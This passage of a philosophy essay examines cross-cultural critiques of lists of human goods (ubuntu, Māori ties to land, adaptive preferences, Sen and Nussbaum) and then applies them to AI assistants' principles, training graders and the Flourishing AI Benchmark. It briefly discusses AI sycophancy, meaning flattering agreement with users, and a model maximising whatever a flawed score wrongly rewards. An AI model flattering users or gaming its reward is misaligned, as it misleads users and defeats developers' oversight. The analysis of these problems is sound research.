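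The philosophers Nimi Hoffmann and Thaddeus Metz discuss an alternative based on ubuntu, a southern African word for humanity or humaneness, in *What Can the Capabilities Approach Learn from an Ubuntu Ethic?* (2017). People often explain ubuntu with the saying that a person is a person through other persons. In Metz's account, we become more fully human by entering into fellowship, which means sharing a way of life with others and caring about how their lives go. Hoffmann and Metz point out that this ethic locates value in relationships between people, whereas the capability approach locates it in what individuals can do and be.

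Nussbaum's list already includes affiliation, but as an opportunity. On her view, a man who could have friends and neighbours but prefers to live alone has everything that justice requires a state to secure for him. In an ubuntu ethic, he is failing at the most important thing in life. So the proposal at least reinterprets affiliation as something people have to practise, and makes it much more important than one item in ten.

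It may also reject the individual as the unit of benefit, but that is less clear. Imagine two sisters who have quarrelled and no longer speak. Both have close friends and children, and neither thinks about the other much. Someone who values relationships for their own sake will say that something is missing between the sisters. If the estrangement makes each sister worse off, an ordinary list can include the loss, perhaps under family ties. If it makes neither worse off, the missing value is not part of either sister's well-being, so a list of what benefits people isn't meant to cover it, though it may still matter morally.

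As an account of well-being, the ubuntu proposal is best understood as reinterpreting an item already on the lists. As an ethic, it goes further and gives people a reason not to use a list of individual benefits as their only standard. It also faces some of the same objections as the lists. Metz trained in the United States, African philosophers disagree about what ubuntu means, and no single account of it can represent the views of a whole continent.

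D'Amato argues in *Human Capabilities and Collectivist Justice* that development work is now done almost entirely by liberal humanists, so most projects promote ideals popular in Western democracies, such as individual freedom and fair political representation. If he is right, a community that cares more about staying together than about its members' options may not find a project that offers what it wants.

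### Māori ties to land and ancestors

Krushil Watene, a Māori philosopher, asks in *Valuing Nature* (2016) how well the capability approach can accommodate the value that Māori find in the natural world. Māori trace their *whakapapa* (genealogy) to particular mountains, rivers and land. A river can therefore be a relative, and the Whanganui tribes have a saying, "I am the river and the river is me." People also have duties of guardianship (*kaitiakitanga*) towards the river.

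The closest item on Nussbaum's list is living in relation to animals, plants and the world of nature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* explains that the goal of the capability approach is human flourishing, so nature matters mainly for what it contributes to human lives. This differs from the Māori view, as does the item's concern with nature in general rather than a particular river. A woman whose family has moved to Auckland may have a garden, a dog and a beach nearby. She then has Nussbaum's capability in full, even though she lives far from the river her ancestors belonged to.

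A tribe's response to an offer of compensation helps to show whether it values its land only as a resource. Suppose a government that once confiscated the tribe's land offers it an equally fertile valley somewhere else. If the land were only a resource, the tribe would lose nothing by accepting. If the members keep insisting that no other valley would do, despite considerable hardship, they evidently value their tie to that particular land. The Whanganui tribes pressed their claim to the river for well over a century, until New Zealand's parliament recognised the river as a legal person in 2017.

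This proposal does add an item missing from all three lists, which we might call belonging to a place and to a line of ancestors. Affiliation concerns other living people, and religion on Finnis's list concerns the universe rather than a particular place. Part of the Māori view is that not only individuals but also the river itself, and a line of descent that includes people not yet born, can do well or badly. One can add the item without accepting this further claim.

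The new item would still have to meet the same standard as the others. Nobody has shown whether it benefits people everywhere or only those who grow up with such ties. If it benefits everyone, city dwellers who don't know where their great-grandparents lived are missing something. Finnis's claim that every society treats its dead with ritual slightly supports this view. Fletcher's earlier argument that a good need not benefit everyone allows for the other view, but the item would then belong on a list for Māori and not on a list for all human beings.

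The objection that the lists omit some goods is the most successful of the four. It has identified at least one good that the philosophers don't mention and can't easily fit under the goods they do list. Inner harmony and status also emerged as omissions when researchers asked ordinary people. Because each list is open to additions, the objection shows that the lists are incomplete without undermining the items already on them. Only Finnis has to retract a claim, because he once held that his seven goods were the only ones.

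### Speaking for people one has not heard

The authority objection is about whether the people who write these lists have the right to speak for others. Alison Jaggar presses it hardest against Nussbaum, and her argument depends on the two ways Nussbaum justifies her list.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nussbaum's main method is to compare ethical theories with our firmest intuitions, such as that rape damages human dignity, and keep the theory that fits best. She also consults people's desires, but gives them a supporting role. She sets aside intuitions that are mistaken or that their holders have never tested against other views. She counts only informed desires, which people form in conditions that respect their dignity, because deprived people may stop wanting what they can't have.

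Jaggar replies that someone has to decide whose disagreement is informed. If a woman in a poor country disagrees with an item, the people who hold the list make that decision, and so they have "final authority" over the moral worth of her voice. An item that ought to come off may therefore stay on, and they will never find out. Jaggar wants actual discussion among the people affected to become the main justification for the list, but she doesn't conclude that we should abandon capabilities.

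The philosopher L. W. Sumner asks a similar question of all objective theories. If a person's own point of view doesn't determine her well-being, who decides what is good for her? Badhwar answers that anyone who knows the objective standards can judge, and that judging someone's life is different from telling her about it. This is true, but it doesn't help when people disagree about what the standards are, which is what worries Jaggar.

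A conversation may also fail because one side misunderstands the other. Charusheela's *Social analysis and the capabilities approach* (2009) begins with what she considers Nussbaum's misreading of a critique by the Nigerian philosopher Nkiru Nzegwu. She traces the misreading to Nussbaum's analysis of society, which she says is where Nussbaum's universalism breaks down into ethnocentrism. Jaggar has made a similar but broader complaint that Nussbaum and Okin encourage readers to blame local traditions for the harm women in poor countries suffer, and to overlook the part Western countries play.

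An author who misunderstands a society can misapply a correct item on a list, but the misunderstanding does not by itself put a wrong item there. Suppose the women of a village own no land individually but control it through their own assembly. An outsider who looks for women's names on title deeds will report that they lack control over their environment. She may be wrong about that even if she is right that control matters.

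Working with local organisations helps an author hear the people they serve, but doesn't guarantee it. Nussbaum learned much from the Self Employed Women's Association, which supports poor working women in India. Basu points out that this association, like most non-governmental organisations in Gujarat, stayed silent during the violence there in 2002, on the grounds that speaking out would endanger its members. An organisation has its own reasons for what it does and doesn't say. Basu thinks social movements should have a larger part in deciding what the capabilities mean in practice, because they argue publicly with states and with their own supporters.

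Nussbaum's main reply separates justifying the list from putting it into practice. She thinks philosophical argument can justify it for every country, but that each country's citizens, legislatures and courts should specify and adopt it. In her view, outsiders may try to persuade them, but military and economic sanctions are legitimate only in very grave cases involving crimes against humanity. She also argues that a claim can be justified before it is widely accepted, as Gandhi's and Martin Luther King's were long before most people agreed with them.

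This fully answers the accusation that Nussbaum wants to force her list on anyone, but only partly answers critics who worry about power, because donors can use money to back up persuasion. Basu describes Western-funded projects that narrowed the agendas of women's movements, and feminist arguments that the US government used to support its policy in Afghanistan. A ministry that needs a donor's grant may adopt the donor's list even if no one threatens sanctions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nivedita Menon thinks Nussbaum's legal and philosophical approach is elitist and too optimistic about constitutions and governments. Leaving the details to the state won't give its poorest citizens a voice if the state doesn't listen to them.

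The comparison with Gandhi and King is also imperfect, because both led movements of the people whose rights they demanded, and those people could stop following them. Vasanti has no such power over Nussbaum, who acknowledges in *Creating Capabilities* that her own arguments support some capabilities Vasanti might not have defended.

Nussbaum is entitled to make those arguments. A moral claim can be correct even if the person it concerns rejects it, so the authority objection can't show that any item is wrong. But it does succeed against the claim that the list expresses what people across the world already agree on. To support that claim, Nussbaum would need to publish people's objections to each item and what she did about them, and let someone else decide which objections were informed.

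## Handling refusals and deciding who may amend the list

Anyone judging whether an objection to a list is informed must first work out what the person objects to. In *A Field of One's Own* (1994), the economist Bina Agarwal describes women in northern India who could legally claim a share of their family's land but leave it to their brothers. Suppose one of these women says she doesn't want the land. She seems to be rejecting part of Nussbaum's list, which includes holding property on equal terms with others.

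Her answer has at least four possible explanations. The list may be wrong, because land is only a means to food and security, and she gets both in other ways. The list may be right about control over property but wrong about the form, if she would gladly accept a share in land that the family held jointly. She may want the land but want her brothers' goodwill more, since she would have to turn to them if her husband died or beat her. Or her preference may be adaptive, shaped by her narrow options, for example if she has never met a woman who farmed her own land.

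A government would respond differently in each case. It might stop treating property as a basic good, register joint titles, give women another source of support, or introduce them to women who farm. A wrong guess could do harm, since a woman whom officials pressed to claim her share might gain a field but become estranged from her brothers.

### Preferences shaped by deprivation

Nussbaum credits Sen with showing that women's preferences have often adjusted to their second-class status. If a government asks only what people now want and how satisfied they are, it will tend to leave things as they are. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes women in a desert area near Mahabubnagar, in southern India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. After they learned about other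 ways of living through a government programme, they began to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

People also adapt in harmless ways. A man of forty who no longer hopes to play football for Brazil is not a victim of injustice. Nussbaum separates harmful from harmless adaptation by looking at what the person has stopped wanting, and she worries when it is a central capability. This test gives sensible results if her list is right, but it can't help show that the list is right. If a woman's indifference to land counts as adaptive because property is on the list, then no amount of indifference could count against putting property there. A theorist could dismiss any dissenter this way, which is much of why Jaggar worries about letting the list's supporters decide whose disagreement is informed.

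The philosopher Serene Khader offers a more careful account in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), which is about how development workers should respond to such preferences. She calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and is one we would expect the person to change in better conditions. Khader doesn't think people with such preferences are generally irrational or unable to choose for themselves. A woman who eats last may be making the best bargain open to her, and she may accept less food than her husband without accepting that he may beat her. Khader thinks development workers who suspect an adaptive preference should talk to the woman and plan any change with her.

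This account still needs a standard of basic flourishing, so some of the circularity remains. Khader wants the standard to be vague enough for people from many cultures to accept. Her main improvement is to include in the diagnosis a prediction that can turn out false. But the prediction tests the diagnosis only if the theorist says beforehand what the better conditions are and how long the change should take. Otherwise the theorist can always reply that conditions haven't improved enough yet.

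If a refusal is correctly diagnosed as adaptation, a defender of the list may set it aside but can't count it in the list's favour. Suppose 80 per cent of women who have never held land would say they don't want it, whether or not it would benefit them. The likelihood ratio is then one, so their refusals shouldn't change the odds that it would. The defender still needs other evidence that land is good for these women. She should also apply the diagnosis at home, since a London lawyer who works eighty hours a week and says she doesn't need close friends may have adapted too.

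### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most informative test is to change the options, provided someone has recorded what people said beforehand. Suppose a government gives women a pension and a legal right to live in their parents' house, so that they no longer depend on their brothers. If women who had said they would like the land but couldn't risk a quarrel now keep their shares, they had valued their brothers' goodwill more than the land. If women who had said land was no use to a woman also change their minds, their preference was probably adaptive. If women accept joint titles but refuse individual ones, they objected to the form of ownership. If they still refuse every kind of title after watching their neighbours farm for ten years, that is evidence against keeping the item on the list.

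New options can shape preferences as much as old ones do. A girl who goes away to school may come to look down on village life because her teachers did. Her change of mind is better evidence if she could easily go back and if people who moved in the other direction agree with her.

Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, proposes five conditions for a basic good that rely on experience in a similar way. Most people want it most of the time. Most people who get it welcome it, even if they didn't want it before. The satisfaction lasts. People who have overlooked its benefit can come to appreciate it. People miss it deeply when they lose it. Health shows why this last condition matters, since we hardly notice our health until we fall ill.

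Reichlin requires all five of these conditions. A deposed king surely misses his throne, but Reichlin excludes power over others, arguing that oppressors tend to lose real friends and gain little lasting satisfaction. That may not be true of all tyrants. His conditions also describe what happens to most people, so to use them across cultures we would have to check them separately in each society. Otherwise, they could hold for most of the world's population but not for most members of a small people.

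An informed refusal is the best evidence against an item, but people may be informed about only some of what they refuse. Many Amish teenagers have some freedom from the community's rules before they decide whether to accept baptism, and the great majority join. They have seen enough of cars and televisions to know what they are giving up, but they know less about higher education because they leave school at about fourteen. Some may also join because they would otherwise see much less of their families. Their choice is therefore fairly good evidence against listing cars as a basic good, but rather poor evidence against listing knowledge.

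It also matters who is refusing. If the brothers report that the women of the village don't want land, the women themselves still need to be asked. Sen (2005) points out in *Human Rights and Capabilities* that criticisms that sound foreign often match those made by people inside the society but outside its mainstream. Calling imprisoned Iranian dissidents ambassadors of Western values, he says, would add insult to injury. He also argues that when a repressive regime prevents open discussion, its disregard for a right is no argument against that right. So a researcher should ask people privately and include those with the least power. If even a third of the women want land, it is false to say that the village rejects property.

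Even when a refusal is mistaken, people can disagree about how to respond. Nussbaum would secure the opportunity and leave the choice to the woman. Robeyns (2016), in *Capabilitarianism*, argues that a capability theory may sometimes promote the functioning itself, even for competent adults, because people make systematic mistakes that damage their own interests, and because a generous welfare state may fairly expect its citizens to learn to read or to speak a language that helps them find work. These reasons might support a waiting period before a daughter signs away her share, to protect her from a hasty decision or a bullying relative, but they hardly support forcing her to keep it.

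### Goods that leave a person cold

Some refusals have nothing to do with deprivation. Heathwood (2010), in *Welfare*, imagines a carpenter who enjoys his job and playing softball in the evenings, but gets nothing out of advanced intellectual work. Heathwood finds it hard to believe that the man's life would be any better for him if he went through the motions of studying organic chemistry for its own sake. People who loved him wouldn't urge him to do it, and people who wanted to reward him wouldn't give him a good he didn't care about.

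This is the alienation objection, which holds that a good cannot benefit someone who is indifferent to it. It differs from the charge of parochialism, because the carpenter may come from the same town as the philosopher. But it becomes more pressing across cultures, where an author is more likely to list something to which whole communities are indifferent.

Fletcher replies that the goods on his list already involve favourable attitudes, so a person who is entirely indifferent to friendship doesn't have it. Reichlin objects that wanting a friend to be happy is not the same as wanting friendship. A man may drift into a friendship he never wanted, and his concern for his friend doesn't connect the friendship to his own deepest desires. That is true, but Heathwood asks only for some connection with what the person cares about, and caring about a friend seems to be one. Fletcher's reply therefore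 works fairly well for friendship and achievement. It would not help Finnis with knowledge, because the carpenter could learn a lot of chemistry and still be bored. Finnis would do better to say that the carpenter already enjoys knowing about wood and who won on Saturday.

Reichlin answers that most reasonable people come to value the basic goods once they have experienced them. He allows that a few may never do so, but says this doesn't detract from the goodness of the item. That may be true if the item is good for most people, but Heathwood asks whether it is good for this man, and we can't settle that by looking at most people. A defender who accepts Fletcher's earlier argument against invariabilism could concede that the good doesn't benefit him and still keep it on a list of things that nearly always benefit people.

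The objection also applies to rival theories. Heathwood raises it against hedonism with the example of a climber who cares about reaching the world's highest peaks and has little interest in pleasure. He also notes a problem for theories that count only the desires a person would have if fully informed, since the informed version might want caviar and experimental music, which the actual person hates. Only a theory based on people's actual desires avoids alienation altogether, but it has to accept adaptive preferences as they are.

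If someone has given a good a fair trial and still doesn't care for it, we should be less confident that it benefits him. If most people in a society respond that way, the list's author should stop claiming that it benefits everyone. But somebody has to decide what counts as a fair trial and who Reichlin's reasonable people are. Reichlin also requires an achievement to have a "recognizable place in human life". He accepts stamp collecting by this test and rejects counting blades of grass, but people who had never sent a letter might find the two hobbies equally odd.

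### Nussbaum and Sen on a definite list

Nussbaum and Sen agree that capabilities matter but disagree about whether a theorist should list them. In her 2003 article, Nussbaum argues that Sen's general appeal to freedom is too vague to use in criticising injustice. Freedoms conflict, since a factory's freedom to pollute limits others' freedom to enjoy clean air. Some are trivial, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, and some are bad, such as a husband's freedom to rape his wife without punishment. How much people want a freedom doesn't settle its importance either. A motorcyclist might pay a lot to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little to keep their vote, yet of the two, justice requires only the vote.

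According to Nussbaum, Sen argued in a public discussion in 2001 that freedom is always good in itself, though people can use it badly, just as men can use their strength to beat women. She replies that some freedoms are unjust in themselves, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race, so a society has to say which freedoms are basic entitlements. She also sees no reason to let each nation justify its own list from scratch, since a country's decision that girls don't need schooling wouldn't make it just to deny them schooling.

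Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, replied that he objected only to a single fixed list for every purpose, not to lists in general. His 2005 article gives three reasons. People need lists for different purposes, and the Human Development Index, which he helped to design, used a very short one because it had to rely on available statistics. Conditions also change. In 1947 it was reasonable for India to concentrate on elementary education and basic health, but internet access has since become important there. People also learn from discussion, as when feminist economists drew attention to freedom from fixed family roles. Leaving a capability off a final list gives it a weight of zero in every exercise, whatever the circumstances.

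Nussbaum and Sen are closer than their exchange suggests. Nussbaum calls her list open-ended and expects to revise it, so it is not the "grand mausoleum" that Sen opposes. Sen calls her use of a list to set out minimal rights extremely useful. They still disagree about whether a philosopher can justify an item before the public has discussed it. Nussbaum seems right that a philosopher can, because the case against marital rape was sound long before most legislatures accepted it. But Sen is right that the philosopher may be mistaken, and is more likely to find out if other people can challenge her.

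Public discussion needs safeguards too. Sen quotes Nelson Mandela's memory of meetings at the regent's house in Mqhekezweni, where everyone who wanted to speak could do so, to show that democratic ideas are not only Western. In the same passage of his autobiography, Mandela adds that women counted as second-class citizens. Such a meeting could have removed women's property rights from a list without hearing from any women. Sen's remedy is to include views from a distance. He applies it to rich countries as well, suggesting that outsiders may help in judging American executions as well as stonings under the Taliban.

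Open discussion is not a neutral test either. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that Sen's procedure can't avoid perfectionist assumptions about which ways of living are better. People who think the young should accept their elders' judgement, for example, may reject open scrutiny itself. Sen can defend scrutiny against them, but only by arguing about what is good for people, a question he hoped to leave to the public.

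### Five ways of choosing the items

Alkire thinks Nussbaum's position leaves too little room for public discussion, while Sen's gives researchers no systematic guidance. She identifies five methods that researchers already use to choose the dimensions of poverty, often without saying so. These methods would work equally well for choosing basic goods.

| Method | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
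| Use existing data | It is quick, and many countries may already have comparable figures. | The figures may have nothing to do with what people value. |
| Make assumptions, perhaps from a theory | Critics can challenge the assumptions if the author states them. | They may be wrong, or the author may assert them as ideology. |
| Adopt a public consensus, such as human rights | It has some legitimacy, and researchers can compare places and years. | It may hide conflict, and poor people may have had no part in it. |
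| Hold continuing discussions with the people concerned | People choose the items and can revise them. | Local elites may dominate, and the results are hard to compare. |
| Study evidence about people's values | Researchers can use it where conflict rules out a direct discussion. | People can't object to what researchers conclude about them. |

The methods that make comparison easiest tend to give people the least say. SUNGI, a Pakistani organisation that Alkire describes, spent six to twelve months with each village before signing a partnership. The villagers then drew up a development plan. Where men and women met separately, each group chose its own priorities, and they negotiated a compromise if these differed. This gave women a better chance to dissent than a single meeting would have. But SUNGI completed 119 of these plans, and their priorities differed, so nobody could use them to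 judge which village was doing best.

Researchers can reduce this problem by combining methods. Alkire suggests starting a discussion with a vague checklist, so that people don't forget a whole area of life, and then letting them specify or reject the items. This makes a list useful even to people who don't accept its authority. She adapts Finnis's goods for her checklist, in a version that includes inner peace.

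Alkire also sets out four criteria that Robeyns proposed in 2003. Authors should state their list explicitly and defend it. They should explain and justify the method that produced it. If they mean to apply it, they should first write an ideal list and then a feasible one, so that readers can see what they dropped for lack of data or political support. Finally, the ideal list should include everything important.

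An index that counts years of schooling shows why the two stages matter. If its authors had first put "knowledge" on an ideal list, readers would know that schooling was only a substitute for it, and the authors could replace schooling when they had a better measure. The last criterion is the hardest to satisfy, because authors can't easily notice what they have never thought of. Fletcher does well on the first two criteria, but he hadn't yet tested autonomy, love or aesthetic appreciation, so he couldn't claim to satisfy the last. The criteria make a list easier to challenge, but they don't specify who should rule on the challenge.

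### Revising Nussbaum's list after interviews

The political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit tried to revise a list of basic goods for their book *Disadvantage* (2007). They began with Nussbaum's ten capabilities and Sen's related work, used pilot interviews to help refine their concepts, and then carried out 98 interviews with disadvantaged people and people who provide services to them. They call the method dynamic public reflective equilibrium. In ordinary reflective equilibrium, a philosopher adjusts her principles and her judgements about cases until they fit together. Wolff and de-Shalit also included other people's judgements.

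Their revised list adds doing good to others and living in a law-abiding fashion. Both additions concern what people contribute, whereas much of Nussbaum's list concerns what a state should secure for them. Someone who depends on benefits may badly want to help a neighbour or support herself. Doing good to others also resembles Fletcher's virtue and the fellowship that Metz finds in ubuntu, so it has some support beyond the interviews.

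The interviews don't show that the revised list holds everywhere. The book deals with Britain and Israel, and the researchers still decided whom to interview and how to use the answers. But the interviews did let non-philosophers influence the list, and a team in Kenya or Peru could repeat them. If the same additions came up there without prompting, the case for them would be much stronger.

This suggests that different people should be able to make different changes. Villagers know which form of landholding they can live with, so they should be free to change the form without a philosopher's approval, but not to remove property as a good on behalf of neighbours who want it. Anyone should be able to propose adding a good to the general list or removing one. Because a removal would affect people everywhere, it should require informed refusals from several unrelated societies, judged by someone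 other than the list's author.

### Agreeing on the goods but not the weights

People who agree on every item may still disagree about how much each one matters. Heathwood asks how the knowledge someone gains from a newspaper article compares with the freedom she gains when the government raises the speed limit. Some philosophers doubt that such comparisons have a correct answer. Sen thinks the weight given to each item should depend on circumstances, so that food comes first when people are starving, and shelter may come first when they are well fed but homeless.

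A shared list can still settle some comparisons. Suppose friendship and achievement are the only goods, and we can score three lives on each from 0 to 10. If friendship has weight w, achievement has weight 1 − w.

| Life | Friendship | Achievement | Total | Total at w = 0.7 | Total at w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 4 + 4w | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 8 − 3w | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 3 + w | 3.7 | 3.4 |

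C is the worst life at every weighting, because it has less of both goods than either A or B. Someone who cares only about friendship and someone who cares only about achievement can therefore agree that the person living it needs help most. The order of A and B depends on the weights. A ranks above B only if 4 + 4w is greater than 8 − 3w, which requires w to be greater than 4/7, or about 0.57. A village that gives friendship a weight of 0.7 will prefer A, and one that gives it 0.4 will prefer B. Two villages can still agree on the order if their weights differ. If one chose 0.6 and the other 0.8, both would put A first.

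Measurement errors can also change the order of A and B. If a telephone interview had raised A's friendship score by one point, the true score would be 7. A would then rank above B only if w exceeded 2/3, and C would still rank last.

In *Interview with Jonathan Wolff* (Berges, 2006), Wolff says that he and de-Shalit call an ordering of people by disadvantage robust if it stays the same when the weights change, and weighting sensitive if it doesn't. They propose collecting weights from experts, ordinary citizens, journalists and policy makers and comparing the resulting orderings. They add that disadvantages tend to cluster, so people who do badly in one respect usually do badly in others. Where that is true, a government can identify many of the worst-off people without choosing the correct weights.

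The short cut depends on what is on the list. A tribe that had good housing and high wages but had lost its ancestral river would not look disadvantaged on a list that omitted ties to land. Clustering also shows whom to help, but not yet how. Wolff and de-Shalit suggest concentrating on what they call corrosive disadvantages, which lead to further ones, and fertile functionings, which make others easier to achieve. Identifying these is a job for social scientists.

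Many policies provide one good at the expense of another. In the 1960s and 1970s, British governments cleared slums and moved the residents into tower blocks. The new flats had better heating, sanitation and kitchens, but the move broke up communities and left many people isolated. Wolff thinks that in cases like this it may be impossible to say whether people are better or worse off overall. Planners could have foreseen the loss by using a list that included both housing and friendship, but the residents were better placed to decide whether a warm flat was worth losing their community.

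## Using one standard of benefit in an AI assistant

The developer of an AI assistant has to decide much of what counts as a good answer before anyone asks a question, and for users in many countries at once. A council that plans to clear a street, by contrast, can ask the people who live there what they would lose.

People ask AI assistants how to live. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, examined a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. About 6 per cent of users asked what they themselves should do, such as whether to take a job or move across the world (*How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, 2026). Three-quarters of these conversations were about health, work, relationships or money.

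A list of goods can affect an AI assistant's answers when the developer writes principles for the assistant, when a grader scores practice answers during training, and when evaluators test the finished model. The model learns to produce answers that the grader scores well. The list may never be written down, but a grader who consistently prefers one kind of advice is applying some view of what is good for people.

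### Principles and grades

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, mostly defers to the user. Its *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and the first general principle is to maximise users' autonomy as far as that is safe and feasible. OpenAI prefers instructions that context can override, to "maximally empower end users and avoid being paternalistic". In a February 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions", which includes giving critical feedback when appropriate. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* also mentions respect for users' freedom. None of these passages names friendship, knowledge or health as a good, but many philosophers include autonomy on their lists, so deferring to users still relies partly on such a list.

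OpenAI also limits how far ChatGPT may adapt to a place. Except where local law requires it, localisation can override only the lowest level of instructions, which OpenAI calls guidelines. The higher principles stay fixed while the details vary, much as a general good can take different local forms. This works only if the fixed principles are general enough to apply everywhere.

Anthropic writes more about well-being and calls protecting it a core priority. It says that under its constitution, the document that sets out Claude's principles, guidance should be honest and preserve the user's autonomy. Its study of personal guidance doesn't list goods and leaves open what good guidance is. So far, Anthropic has mainly measured sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. Its earlier post on users' well-being also concentrates on sycophancy, along with conversations about suicide and self-harm.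 Both companies therefore say more clearly what an assistant should avoid than what makes a life go well.

The grades used in training fill part of this gap. To reduce sycophancy, Anthropic had Claude write two answers to each of many invented questions about relationships, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the answers followed the constitution. If the grader takes "autonomy" to mean independence from one's family, Claude will learn that reading and apply it to users everywhere, even though nobody wrote it into the constitution.

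What counts as sycophancy may also vary by culture. Anthropic used an automatic classifier that checked for willingness to push back and to speak frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. It classified 9 per cent of the guidance conversations as sycophantic overall, including 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Some of this is surely flattery, but in places where a good adviser agrees first and raises doubts later, the classifier might mistake courtesy for flattery. Comparing rates by country and having local people check a sample would help to tell the two apart.

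### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

Lists of human goods are most explicit in evaluations of AI models. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which scores models on seven dimensions. Six are the domains of the index that the Global Flourishing Study uses, and the seventh is faith and spirituality.

The benchmark has 1,229 questions, about 69 per cent of which have a fixed correct answer, according to the paper's breakdown. Many of these come from existing exams and AI tests, because those were readily available. The rest are requests for advice, written in the user's own words, such as how to tell whether one is becoming too isolated. Language models playing experts judge the answers to these requests against a list of yes-or-no questions, including whether the advice is actionable.

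Each dimension gets three scores. The objective score is the percentage of fixed questions that the model answers correctly. The subjective score is the judges' average mark for advice on that dimension. The tangential score covers answers to questions about other dimensions. If an answer about retirement savings recommends talking to one's family, the relationships judge marks it too. The combined score for each dimension is the geometric mean of the three (the cube root of their product), and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimensions. The table gives the averages for the 28 models that Hilliard and colleagues tested.

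| Dimension | Objective | Subjective | Tangential | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 32 | 87 | 84 | 58 |
| Relationships | 51 | 83 | 73 | 67 |
| Happiness | 88 | 54 | 58 | 65 |
| Meaning | 49 | 58 | 62 | 56 |
| Health | 60 | 86 | 76 | 72 |
| Finances | 90 | 79 | 77 | 81 |
| Faith | 53 | 39 | 21 | 35 |

The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 72 overall. Hilliard and colleagues set 90 as the target, which they call somewhat arbitrary.

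With a geometric mean, uneven scores lower the total, and a model that scored zero on one dimension would score zero overall, however well it did on the others. This keeps good financial advice from making up for bad health advice, but it still requires a choice of weights, as comparing lives did. All seven dimensions count equally, so a 10 per cent improvement in any one raises the total by about 1.4 per cent (1.1 to the power of 1/7 is about 1.014).

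A more serious problem is that the character score's fixed questions, which make up over a fifth of the whole benchmark, each ask which of two actions is clearly wrong by "ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". One of the actions is talking to one's mother on the phone for an entire shift at work. Americans' views on this may be useful to know, but they are a strange measure of whether a model would benefit a user in Senegal.

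These questions may not even measure knowledge of American morals. Guessing among four answers should produce a score of about 25, but 11 of the 28 models scored lower, some below 10. Such low scores suggest a problem with the format, or a systematic misreading of the question, more than ignorance. The judges gave the same models an average of 87 for their advice about character.

Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may lean towards Western psychology and that they have not examined its effects in other countries. They add that only a study over time could show whether a model's advice helps people flourish. The benchmark measures whether answers resemble what its authors and judges consider good advice.

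### Faith as a seventh dimension

The companies Gloo and Valkyrie Intelligence built the benchmark with contributors from Biblica. Gloo provides technology to churches and other religious organisations, and Biblica translates and distributes the Bible. A secular critic could easily conclude that these organisations have written their own ideal into a test for everyone. The Faith score also has a large effect on the results, and without it o3's overall score would rise from 72 to about 78.

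Some of the reasoning behind the addition is weak. Hilliard and colleagues cite research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, finding that people who have faith and belong to an active church tend to flourish in other ways. At most, this shows that faith leads to other goods. VanderWeele, whose work supplied the first six dimensions, regards religious community, like family and work, as a pathway to flourishing rather than one of its main components.

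A religious critic could object that the list has a secular bias. Hilliard and colleagues say that communion with God is a large part of what flourishing means for many believers, and a list that omits it may reflect the habits of secular universities. Almost everyone in the 2001 South African survey also accepted religion when interviewers mentioned it. A defender of the six dimensions cannot exclude faith simply because it may be a means to other goods, since the list includes financial security, which is acknowledged to be one.

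To judge between these critics, it would help to know whether the faith dimension fits forms of religion other than the builders' own, and whether it would reward religious advice to people who don't want it. Knowing who built the test doesn't settle this, and neither do the low scores. The o3 model answered 74 per cent of the factual questions about world religions correctly, and its combined score of 43 is low mostly because its tangential score was 25. The judges looked only at the answer when deciding whether it was relevant to faith, so they could miss a question that called for a religious reply. To check for bias, Gloo could ask Hindus, Muslims, Buddhists and atheists to mark the same answers, and publish the overall score with and without the faith dimension.

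Like Gloo, *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) adds such a dimension. It proposes judging AI systems by their effects on physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Ruan and Teubner work at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, which VanderWeele directs, yet the paper's list has no separate heading for character or meaning. The paper calls for a democratic process to specify the details, and says that its measure is not "a ready-made universal reward function". That caution is sensible, because a model trained to maximise a score will also maximise anything the score wrongly rewards.

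### Letting users set the goals

Some researchers hope to support flourishing without imposing a list. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that work on AI safety has focused on preventing harm, much as psychology once focused on mental illness. They want assistants that also help people live well, in a "pluralistic, polycentric, context-sensitive, and user-authored way". "Polycentric" here means that many legitimate bodies oversee AI systems instead of one institution. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

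Laukkonen and colleagues think the parts of a good life vary with culture and circumstance, but they also say research finds common patterns, such as the importance of social connection. An assistant could therefore start from these patterns. They warn, however, that an assistant becomes paternalistic if it has hidden values, steers users towards a narrow set of values and presents this as kindness. Their remedy is to rely on the user's consent. She may ask for an assistant that holds her to her long-term goals or one that simply follows instructions, and they think she, not the developer, should make that choice.

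This is a good answer for users who know what they want and say so, but many people never change a setting, so the developer's default decides for them. Consent also doesn't deal with adaptive preferences, because a woman who has stopped hoping for an education may sincerely ask for help being content without one. Laukkonen and colleagues want both individuals and communities to keep the power to decide an assistant's aims, but when a user and her community disagree, the assistant has to follow one of them.

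### Advice that a user can act on

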